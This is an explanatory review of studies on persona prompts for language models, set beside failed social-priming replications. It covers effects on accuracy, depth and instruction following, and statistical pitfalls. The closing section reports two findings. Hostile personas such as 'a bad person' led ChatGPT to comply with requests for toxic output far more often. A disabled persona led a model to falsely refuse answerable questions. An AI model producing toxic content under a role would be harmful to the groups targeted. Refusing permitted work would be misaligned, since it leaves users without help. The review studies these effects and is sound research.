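# Persona Prompts: Why Studies of Their Effects Disagree, and What Failed Priming Replications Teach

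## Persona prompts, priming experiments and the measures used to judge them

A persona prompt is text that assigns a language model a role, an identity or an expertise before the model does a task. A typical one is "You are an expert in physics", and many people call the technique role prompting. Users took it up soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit post of June 2023 that put "Act as a {role}" into a guide to prompting. Researchers then began to measure how persona prompts affect a model's answers. Some studies report better answers, some report worse ones, and many find no difference distinguishable from chance.

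Social psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Starting in the 1990s, they reported that small cues, such as a few minutes spent thinking about professors, changed how people performed on an unrelated task. Later attempts to repeat several of the best-known experiments failed. Persona and priming studies share a basic design, and readers need the same few statistical terms to follow either.

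### One question, several prompts

Luz de Araujo and colleagues pair the sample question "What do elephants think of humans?" with the persona "You are an expert in biology." To find out whether the persona helps, a researcher sends the model the question at least once with the persona in front and at least once without it, which is the control prompt. The persona effect is the score with the persona prompt minus the score with the control prompt.

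| Prompt | Text in front of "What do elephants think of humans?" |
|---|---|
| Control: bare question | nothing |
| Control: default assistant | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Expert persona | "You are an expert in biology." |
| Demographic persona | "You are a Muslim woman." |
| Irrelevant persona | "Your favorite color is green." |

The two controls are not interchangeable. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, used the bare question as their control. They note that "You are a helpful assistant" was part of ChatGPT's default instructions, and that sentence already assigns a role. Their list of 162 personas also includes "AI assistant". One researcher's baseline can therefore be very close to another's persona, and a claim that an expert persona "added two points" means little without knowing the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues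 reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found several without a no-persona control. Such studies can rank personas against one another, but they cannot show that any of them beats using no persona.

A persona can also go in different parts of a model's input. Most chat models take a user prompt, which the person at the keyboard types, and a system prompt, which comes before it and applies to the whole conversation. The product's developer usually writes the system prompt. OpenAI's current guide calls the developer's part the "developer message". OpenAI gives it priority over the user's part and compares the two to a function and its arguments in a programming language. The developer sets the rules, and the user supplies the case to which the model applies them. The same six words about biology may therefore carry different weight in the two positions.

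Persona prompts also vary in wording. Besides "You are a lawyer", Zheng and colleagues tried versions that begin with "Imagine", and versions such as "You are talking to a fireman", which assign the role to the listener without specifying the model's identity.

### Expert, demographic and irrelevant personas

An expert persona is described as having knowledge that should be relevant to the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues wrote one by hand for each subject and had a language model write more for each question, at three levels of specificity. For the elephant question, these were expertise in biology, in zoology and in elephants.

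Demographic personas name a social group. Researchers mostly study them for reasons other than accuracy. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined whether some identities make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. They tested 15 personas covering gender, race, religion and disability. Each had a single attribute ("a woman", "a Muslim person"), so they did not test combinations like "a Muslim woman".

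Irrelevant personas have no sensible connection with the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used twelve first names and six favourite colours. A liking for green, for example, is included because few people would expect it to help with algebra. It works rather like a placebo. If adding it changes scores, some of the change under an expert persona may also come simply from adding a sentence.

The boundaries depend on the task. A persona's religion has no bearing on whether one sentence logically follows from another, but it might reasonably affect a judgement of whether a remark is offensive. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues chose their tasks with that contrast in mind. Some personas don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Zheng and colleagues included family roles such as "mother", and Luz de Araujo and colleagues included levels of schooling from "uneducated" to graduate level.

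Studies also differ in what they count as a good result. Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model given an expert persona should do at least as well as one given no persona, that an irrelevant persona should change nothing, and that a model playing someone with little schooling should score lower than one playing a graduate. By these criteria, a drop in accuracy is a fault when the persona is "expert in biology" but faithful acting when it is "uneducated", so an average over all personas mixes faults with faithful acting.

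### Why people use them

People use persona prompts partly because the companies that make the models recommend them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says under the heading "Give Claude a role" that a role in the system prompt focuses the model's "behavior and tone" and that even one sentence makes a difference. In its example, the system prompt describes a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python, and the user prompt is a question about sorting a list. OpenAI suggests opening the developer message with a section on the assistant's identity, meaning its purpose, style and goals. It also advises programmers to define the agent's role when they use GPT-6 Astra for coding.

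In November 2025, Anthropic's guidance still listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons for role prompting, and Anthropic claimed there that a role could significantly boost performance in complex work such as legal analysis. The current entry on roles no longer mentions accuracy but keeps tone and focus. Neither version includes test results, so the change is weak evidence about what roles do, though it fits a more modest view of them.

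The older guidance illustrated its claim with a software contract. In the sample answers, the model called the agreement fairly standard when given no role, but found serious risks and advised against signing when given the role of general counsel at a large technology company. However, the second prompt also explained that the contract concerned the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. A reader cannot tell which addition produced the sterner answer, whereas a controlled test would change only the persona. The guidance also showed only one answer to each prompt.

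Improving accuracy is only one use of personas. Papers in the review by Luz de Araujo and colleagues applied them to programming, mathematics and medical questions, but also to creative writing and research ideas, which have no answer key. A company may want a persona to give its product a consistent voice and not care whether it also improves accuracy.

### The professor experiment

In psychology, priming means that exposure to one thing alters the response to the next. In one of the simplest cases, people recognize the word "doctor" faster when they have just seen "nurse". Social psychologists applied the idea to behaviour. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1996 experiment in which participants who unscrambled words that evoke old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", afterwards walked to the elevator more slowly than participants who unscrambled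 neutral words. The claim behind such experiments, called social priming, is that an incidental cue changes a person's later behaviour without the person noticing. Goal priming research assumes the same about motives, and *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes the typical cue as "superficially unrelated to the task".

Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg applied the idea to knowledge in *The relation between perception and behavior* (1998). Their participants thought about professors or soccer hooligans and then took a general-knowledge test. They reported that thinking about professors raised scores and thinking about hooligans lowered them. O'Donnell and colleagues later prepared a version for many laboratories. In it, a computer showed students the sentence "Imagine that you are a typical university professor", followed by a short description of professors.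 The students wrote about themselves in that role for five minutes and then answered 30 trivia questions.

The professor-priming experiment resembles a test of the prompt "You are an expert in biology". In both, an identity comes first, questions with known answers follow, and the researcher compares average scores between conditions. The identity contains none of the answers, so any gain has to come from better use of what the student or the model already has. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg suggested that the professor stereotype led people to use cleverer strategies, concentrate harder or feel more confident. People who recommend expert personas often have a similar explanation in mind.

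O'Donnell and colleagues compared people primed with professors to people primed with hooligans, and had no unprimed group. If they had found a difference, it could have meant that the professor prime helped, that the hooligan prime hurt, or both. Persona studies without a control prompt have the same problem.

The analogy is limited because the students were told that the writing task and the quiz were unrelated, whereas a persona prompt is an open instruction in the same text as the question. Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013), in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, treat this difference as important. They set apart an earlier study that had explicitly told participants to take a professor's point of view, because they considered its effect to be of a different sort. Laboratories that repeated the professor experiment found practically no difference, but this does not show that persona prompts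 do nothing. The priming record is useful mainly for showing how experiments with this design can mislead the people who run them.

### Reading a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. One example is MMLU, a large multiple-choice test in subjects from law to natural science. Zheng and colleagues drew 2,410 questions from it. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly.

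Suppose a model answers 400 questions. It gets 280 right (70%) with the control prompt and 292 right (73%) with an expert persona. The persona effect is the difference, 3 percentage points. It is also an improvement of about 4 percent, because 292 is about 4 percent more than 280, and careless reports confuse the two. When O'Donnell and colleagues write that the professor group in the original experiment did "13% better", the phrase on its own could mean either.

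Another 400 questions of the same sort would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error is how far an estimate typically lies from the true value because of sampling alone. Treating the two scores in the example as independent gives a standard error of about 3.2 points for the gap, which is larger than the gap.

The analyst can get a more precise estimate by comparing the answers question by question, since the same questions were used with both prompts. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the persona turned 32 wrong answers into right ones and 20 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 12, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison as a general practice because it requires nothing extra.

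A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual formula, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the paired example, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the effect is not statistically significant. The p-value leads to the same conclusion. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if the persona had no effect, and here it is about 0.095, above the 0.05 maximum that most researchers accept.

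There can be a real effect even when the result is not significant. The interval leaves room for a gain of 6 points, which many users would welcome, and for a slight loss. A significant effect can also be small, since with enough questions a gain of a fraction of a point will pass the test. The size of the effect and its interval matter more than whether the result is significant. Chandrahas (2026) gives a good example of a complete report in *evalci*, with a difference of 3.1 points, an interval from 1.2 to 5.0, a p-value of 0.002 and 1,319 questions. Much published work gives only the two scores. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

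### Two questions about any persona effect

Disagreements over persona prompts are about whether a reported effect is real, so that repeating the same comparison would show it again, and whether it holds beyond the prompts, models and tasks on which researchers found it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (2026) makes a related distinction for test scores. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Applying persona results requires generalizing even further, because a user will probably have a different model and a different persona sentence as well as different questions. Using ten times as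 many questions would reduce the standard error in the example to about a third, but it would not show how another model responds to the same persona.

Researchers replicate a study by repeating it to see whether they get the same result. A direct replication keeps the procedure as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes many elements. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* warns against accepting a conceptual replication as a substitute for a direct one. If a persona that helped one model fails to help another under new wording, the first result may have been luck, or it may have been true only of the first model. Repeating the original test on the original model would help show which explanation is right, but that requires knowing which model it was. OpenAI cautions that even different snapshots within one model family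 can give different results. Of the 21 papers that Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed, 15 tested only OpenAI models, often identifying them only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-3.5".

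## What persona prompts do to accuracy and answer quality

One of those 21 papers, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), did identify its model exactly, and it attributed unusually large gains to personas. The paper tested the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on twelve sets of reasoning problems, with and without a role. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On Last Letter, where the model has to join the last letters of several words, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. The role helped on ten of the twelve sets and made practically no difference on the other two, where ChatGPT already scored above 97%. Later experiments mostly found much smaller changes, and some found losses.

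### Roles and longer reasoning

Kong and colleagues built each persona from an exchange with ChatGPT rather than a single line. For arithmetic, they told ChatGPT that it was "an excellent math teacher" who always taught problems correctly, and that the user was one of its students. ChatGPT accepted the role. The researchers collected several such replies, kept the one they found most immersive, and placed the whole exchange before every question. In other tasks, ChatGPT played the coin in a puzzle about coin flips and a recorder in a puzzle about people swapping objects.

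One plausible explanation for the gains is that the teacher role leads the model to explain its reasoning. Models often do better on problems that need several steps when they write out the intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Before Kong and colleagues, other researchers had prompted models to do this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT was asked about two boys' heights without a persona, and it added 3 inches to 4 feet and got 7 inches. When given the role of a maths teacher, it first converted the feet to inches and solved the problem correctly.

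On Last Letter, this probably accounts for much of the gain. ChatGPT struggled to produce steps for these puzzles unprompted, and Kong and colleagues report that either the role or the step-by-step sentence could elicit them. The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps when given only the question. The table shows percent accuracy on the six arithmetic sets.

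| Problem set | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| AddSub | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| MultiArith | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| SingleEq | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 |

On AQuA, the role added about 10 points and the step-by-step sentence added less than half a point. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the sentence did slightly better than the role. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role can trigger more effective reasoning in some fields, and the AQuA and SVAMP results fit that conclusion.

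But their prompts also contained more than a role. The recorder was told to "fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to show the working, and the teacher in the Last Letter prompt was already explaining how to build the new word. As with Anthropic's software contract, comparing these prompts with the bare question can't isolate the effect of the role.

The ChatGPT of mid-2023 also differs greatly from current models, many of which reason at length without being prompted to. If part of the gain came from eliciting step-by-step reasoning, those models may already have that part without a persona prompt.

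### How Zheng and colleagues reversed their conclusion

Zheng and colleagues came to opposite conclusions in two versions of the same paper. In the November 2023 version, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, they tested 3 models on 2,457 MMLU questions and wrote that adding interpersonal roles "consistently improves" performance.

In January 2024, Jurgens, one of the researchers, told the news outlet The Markup that choosing a role from the question's subject had brought no benefit. Pei said the team had expected the engineer role to do better on engineering questions, but that this didn't seem to be true. The team had also tried and failed to predict which role would suit which question.

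Schulhoff (2024) doubted even the general gain. In *Is Role Prompting Effective?*, published in July 2024, he examined the graph of role scores from the first version and concluded that the differences between roles were probably not significant. He had also tested GPT-4-turbo on about 2,000 MMLU questions. His "Genius" prompt described an Ivy League professor who never makes mistakes, and his "Idiot" prompt described a person who fails at everything. The Idiot prompt scored 2.2 points higher than the Genius prompt, which came last of all the prompts he tried. The test covered only one model and one pair of extreme prompts, but the result counts against the idea that a model performs at whatever level its persona describes.

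The October 2024 version, *Personas in System Prompts Do Not Improve Performances of Large Language Models*, tested 162 personas on 2,410 questions with models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). It put each persona into four different sentences and estimated the persona's effect with a regression that compared it with asking the question with no persona and allowed for differences between models. No persona scored significantly higher than the question alone. Most made no significant difference on any of the six main models, and a few, such as "ecologist" on Mistral, lowered accuracy. No persona had a significant effect on either of the two main Qwen models, while more personas lowered accuracy on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one.

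Some differences between personas remained. Gender-neutral roles such as "parent" did better than "mother" or "father", and prompts that described the listener did better than prompts that described the model. Personas from the question's own field beat personas from other fields by 0.4 percentage points. That gap is statistically significant but too small for a user to notice, so it hardly contradicts what Jurgens had told The Markup.

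Zheng and colleagues found accuracy well above the control only when they chose the best persona for each question after seeing which ones had led to the right answer. Users can't choose this way, and some of the gain would appear even if personas acted at random. When the researchers chose personas in advance, by similarity to the question or with a trained classifier, most methods were barely better than a random pick, and on Qwen they were worse.

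Both the models and the questions changed between the two versions, so a reader cannot tell which change removed the original gain. The paper therefore supports different claims depending on which version is cited.

The later version does not refute Kong and colleagues, however. Zheng and colleagues told their chat models to "Reply with only the option number", so they tested whether a persona improves a model's immediate choice, without written reasoning. If personas help by making a model work through a problem, this experiment would not detect the benefit.

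### Experts, names and schooling across 27 tasks

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others, mainly in mathematics, had free-form answers. The researchers defined a measure for each of their three expectations about personas and calculated it separately for every model and task.

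Expertise Advantage is the persona effect of an expert persona and should not be negative. Robustness is the lowest persona effect in a group of irrelevant personas, such as the twelve first names, and should be zero. If eleven names change nothing and "Victor" lowers the score by 5 points, Robustness is −5.

Fidelity is the Kendall's tau between two rankings of the same personas, one by the ability each persona implies and one by the model's accuracy with it. Tau is the number of persona pairs in the expected order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of schooling make 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, tau is 9/15, or 0.6. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

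Expert personas raised accuracy or did not change it significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most, with significant gains in 37% of tasks when its persona was an expert in the right subfield. Personas with very narrow expertise lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many. Across models, expert personas fairly consistently helped or did no harm in history, but did harm or failed to help in physics and engineering.

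Averaged over all models and tasks, expert personas tailored to each question produced significant gains, especially the more specific ones, but handwritten expert personas did not. Some of the gain may come from naming the topic, because a prompt that calls the model an expert in Minoan civilization also indicates what the question is about. A control prompt that named the topic without assigning an identity would help separate the two effects.

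Names and favourite colours lowered accuracy more than they should have. Robustness differed significantly from zero in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the attribute, usually because accuracy fell. The largest drops were close to 30 points. Taking the lowest of twelve results makes names appear harmful even when they have no effect, but irrelevant personas also significantly lowered average accuracy across all models and tasks. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

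In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's education, as expected, in roughly half to nearly nine-tenths of tasks. The smaller versions and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. Across all models, each step up in education added 0.7 points of accuracy, and each step from broad to narrow expertise added 0.8. Each step closer to the right field added only 0.2 points, so two separate research groups have now found that matching the expert to the subject matters very little for accuracy.

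Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to fix these faults by prompting. They either told the model that irrelevant details must not affect its answer, or had it answer without a persona and then revise that answer in character. In models of 70 billion parameters or more, these methods made names and colours less harmful and preserved the benefit of expertise. In smaller models they lowered performance, so a user of a small model is better off leaving out the irrelevant details.

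### Lower accuracy on MMLU, mixed scores on MT-Bench

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested personas of three lengths on small models, mostly of 7 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy fell in all four subject groups. Overall, it dropped from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. These requests have no simple answer key, so an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, rated each answer from 1 to 10. With long expert personas, scores rose in five categories, including gains of 0.65 in extracting information from a text and 0.60 in science and engineering. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

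Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with style, format and safety but make models worse at recalling knowledge, and they attribute the difference to different stages of training. In one of their examples, a model with a writing persona drafted an email requesting feedback on a financial report. It added a subject line and a numbered list of points, and its score rose from 7 to 9. In another, a model without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but with a maths persona it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

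Their results for individual models are less consistent. The next table compares each model's default system prompt with an expert persona matched to the category.

| Model | MMLU, default | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, default | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
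| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

MMLU accuracy fell in every model, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. Llama's score on social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, when random guessing among four options would score about 25%. A drop that large is more likely to have happened because the persona led Llama to reply in a form that the scoring method couldn't parse, or to do something other than choose an option, than because Llama forgot the answers. The drop still matters to anyone who needs a usable answer, but it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

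The MT-Bench gains don't hold for every model either. On Mistral, the expert persona lowered the score in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where Hu and colleagues say personas should help. The sizes of the category changes are also uncertain. The full results for Qwen2.5-7B put the humanities loss at 0.85 and the extraction gain at only 0.20. The margin of error on the coding score with a persona is about one point.

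The two R1 models in the table had extra training on written-out reasoning. Nearly any persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the added text prompted longer reasoning and that the identity hardly mattered. Kong and colleagues' teacher experiment raised a similar question but lacked the control that the mismatched personas provide here.

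Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, a small add-on that learns which requests benefit from a persona and leaves the model unchanged for the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised the MT-Bench average to 7.76, so applying personas selectively can avoid the loss of accuracy, at least on this model.

### Deeper answers that are harder to read

People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely want a multiple-choice answer. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and had GPT-4o mini answer each one under four conditions. The first used a neutral instruction with no role, and the second used a plain expert role, such as "You are an expert economist". In the other two, software picked a detailed role from a list of 38, either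 by matching the question's text or by having a language model choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

Personas raised scores for expert depth and lowered them for clarity. The overall average hid most of this effect because it barely changed, from 4.39 with no role to between 4.35 and 4.38 with one. The plain expert sentence raised depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Roles chosen from a shortlist raised depth to 3.92 and lowered clarity to 4.55. Accuracy stayed at 4.05 with the plain sentence and slipped to 4.01 with the shortlisted roles.

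Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, answers averaged 4.40 with the shortlisted role and 4.38 without a role. On requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, they averaged 4.32 with the role and 4.44 without one. Xiao and colleagues think that people asking for advice benefit from caution and structure, while people asking for an explanation mainly want plain language.

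Part of this result follows from the wording of the detailed roles, which was meant to encourage professional terminology, so the lower clarity scores are hardly surprising. The plain expert sentence is a better test because it doesn't request such terminology, and it reduced clarity less. The detailed roles also produced considerably longer answers, and LLM judges may reward length and technical vocabulary as signs of depth.

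*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger test on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and made two otherwise identical versions of each request, one with the role and one without. For example, one user had asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, and the persona version added "as a data scientist". Each model continued the conversation with a simulated user for up to five turns. A Qwen model then judged the answers against a checklist written from the version without the role, so that answers would earn no credit merely for sounding like a data scientist.

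In the sepsis case, the answer without a role described a generic prediction method. With the role, the model addressed the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment, could be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, a larger change than in most cases. The next table gives the average depth score and the share of requests in which the model followed every formatting instruction.

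| Model | Depth (1–5), without → with persona | Instructions followed, without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 → 3.76 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 → 3.91 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
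| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

Depth rose clearly in six of the eight models and hardly moved in Claude and Llama. Longer answers explain only part of the gain. In the Qwen family, the gain was 0.97 overall and 0.46 among pairs of similar length. Ji and colleagues also had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rescore 200 pairs of Qwen answers. All of them gave the persona answers higher depth scores, though the difference was very small for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.05).

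The judges disagreed on whether the persona made the content more correct. Qwen and Gemini rated it slightly more correct, while GPT-5.4 and Claude rated it slightly less. The evidence for depth is therefore much better than the evidence for correctness, and a reader could easily mistake depth for correctness. Some of the added detail had no support in the conversation. Ji and colleagues examined 321 unsupported details from the largest Qwen model with a persona, and found that about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions.

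### Why instruction following fell

Ji and colleagues' test used formatting instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a given phrase. They added one to three of these instructions to each request and counted a success only if the model obeyed all of them. With a persona, success fell in every model, by 17 to 30 points. No LLM judge was involved, so judge bias cannot explain the drop.

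Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to the expert role encouraging explanation, which makes some rules harder to follow. In their example, a user wanted a search pattern for finding mentions of a German "13th month salary" and allowed no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and usage notes containing four commas, and said that the pattern itself had none. The drops were largest for rules about the body of the text, such as required words and length limits, and smaller for rules about titles and section labels, which fits this explanation.

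Other results fit the account poorly. Llama had the largest drop and Claude had a drop of 17 points, although neither model's answers became deeper. Adjusting for answer length made practically no difference.

The scores with a persona are also strangely alike. Models that scored between 75% and 89% without a persona all scored between 52% and 60% with one, and GPT-5.4 scored only 6 points above a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. If the drop came from how each model handles a role, the scores of such different models should be further apart. The pattern suggests that something in the test itself made certain requests hard for every model once they included a role.

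The way the researchers added the rules could explain part of the difference. They attached the same sentences to both versions of a request, so the rules alone cannot have caused it. But the original users had not asked for these rules, and some suit the task poorly. The sepsis request called for explanations and Python code in exactly eight sentences, a limit that a brief, generic answer can meet but a thorough one almost has to break. Another request called for a long medical case study without commas. The model refused when it had no role and wrote the study when it was a "Medical Researcher", but a short refusal can avoid commas far more easily than a long case study can.

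Ji and colleagues removed rules that conflicted with the task, but they tried only one way of adding the rest. They did not put the rules in the system prompt, repeat them after the role, or say that they applied to the whole reply. They also did not include an irrelevant persona as a placebo. The fall is well established for this test, but its size in ordinary use is uncertain, particularly where users set rules that suit the task. Until someone tests other arrangements, developers who need exact output, such as JSON for another program to read, have good reason to check it with and without the persona.

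GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already have successors, so these figures may not hold for the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Which results conflict

The studies conflict most sharply on MMLU. Testing Qwen2.5-7B, Zheng and colleagues found that none of 162 personas changed its accuracy significantly, while Hu and colleagues found that matched expert personas lowered it by 2.7 points. For their controls, Zheng and colleagues used no system prompt and Hu and colleagues kept the default one. This difference explains little, because Qwen lost only 0.4 points when Hu and colleagues emptied its system prompt. The remaining possible explanations are the wording and length of the personas, the choice of questions and the format of the answers.

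Other disagreements come from measuring different things. Hu and colleagues say that personas improve format, based on whether a judge likes the layout of an email. Ji and colleagues say that personas make models break formatting rules, based on whether a program finds a comma. A single answer could do well on one test and fail the other. Similarly, the greater depth in Xiao and colleagues' test is compatible with no gain on MMLU, since answers can be deeper without being correct more often.

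| Study | Task | Models | Control prompt | Outcome measured | Direction with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Reasoning problems | ChatGPT (2023) | Bare question | Accuracy, with written reasoning | Up on 10 of 12 sets |
| Zheng and colleagues (2024 version) | MMLU | Four open families | Bare question | Accuracy, option number only | No gain, some losses; conflicts with Hu and colleagues on MMLU |
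| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 27 knowledge and reasoning tasks | Nine open models | No persona | Accuracy | Experts: mostly flat or up. Names and colours: often down |
| Hu and colleagues | MMLU | Five small open models | Default system prompt | Accuracy | Down in all five; conflicts with Zheng and colleagues |
| Hu and colleagues | MT-Bench | Five small open models | Default system prompt | Judge's score | Mixed, by category and model |
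| Xiao and colleagues | Advice and explanations | GPT-4o mini | Neutral instruction | Judge's scores on six qualities | Depth up, clarity down, average nearly flat |
| Ji and colleagues | Real users' requests | Eight models, including GPT-5.4 | Same request without the role | Judge's checklist | Depth up in six, flat in two |
| Ji and colleagues | Same requests with added rules | Same eight models | Same request without the role | Rules checked by a program | Down in all eight |

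## What persona prompts do to refusals and harmful output

A persona can also change whether a model answers at all. Researchers measure three outcomes: how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones (false refusal), and how toxic or biased its answers are. Each outcome needs its own test, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests while also refusing every harmless one.

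### Toxic output under hostile personas

The best-known early result is about toxicity. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to give gpt-3.5-turbo 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a good person". They told the model to copy the persona's style and asked it to say something about each of more than 100 countries, religions, professions and other subjects. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is.

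The average toxicity score was 0.11 without a persona, 0.06 for "a good person", 0.14 for "a normal person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". When asked outright for something toxic, the model complied 13% of the time without a persona and 96% of the time as "a bad person". The paper's claim that a persona can raise toxicity up to sixfold comes from comparisons like these. Personas of real people mostly had smaller effects. Dictators averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15.

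The design raised all the scores. Most requests asked for something negative ("Say something bad about..."), and the researchers kept only the worst of five answers. Toxicity was 0.28 with that wording and 0.17 with the neutral "Say something about". But the control prompt had the same requests and scoring, so these choices can't explain the gap between personas. In a separate test, the model completed 2,000 unfinished phrases once each, and the persona "a bad person" still raised the score from 0.09 to 0.42.

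Much of this is a model following instructions to talk like a bad person and produce something bad. Safety training is supposed to override such instructions, so the result shows a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards at the time. But it is poor evidence that an ordinary persona, such as a tutor or a physicist, makes a model toxic.

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated the design, translating the personas into Chinese and using 240 social groups as subjects. They collected more than 1.4 million answers from four models and divided the toxicity with each persona by the toxicity without one, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Hostile personas raised toxicity in all four models, but the ratio usually stayed between 1 and 1.3 in Hunyuan, while it reached 9.4 in Qwen and passed 10 in DeepSeek.

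Ernie's ratio passed 40, mainly because its toxicity without a persona was close to zero, so even a moderate rise produced a very large ratio. Hunyuan's ratio was low partly because it refused more often than the other models, and Liu and colleagues scored toxicity only in answers that weren't refusals.

### Declining in character

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the ChatGPT toxicity paper, studied how demographic personas affect reasoning. It tested four models with 19 personas, covering race, gender, religion, disability and politics, on 24 sets of questions, mostly from MMLU. Its main model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the same version that Kong and colleagues used for their maths teacher persona.

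When this model played a physically disabled person, its accuracy was on average 33% lower, in relative terms, than when it played an able-bodied person. The difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, the model declined to answer, citing limits that it wrongly attributed to the persona. These abstentions lower the accuracy score, but they are false refusals. In the remaining errors, the model reasoned badly without mentioning the disability.

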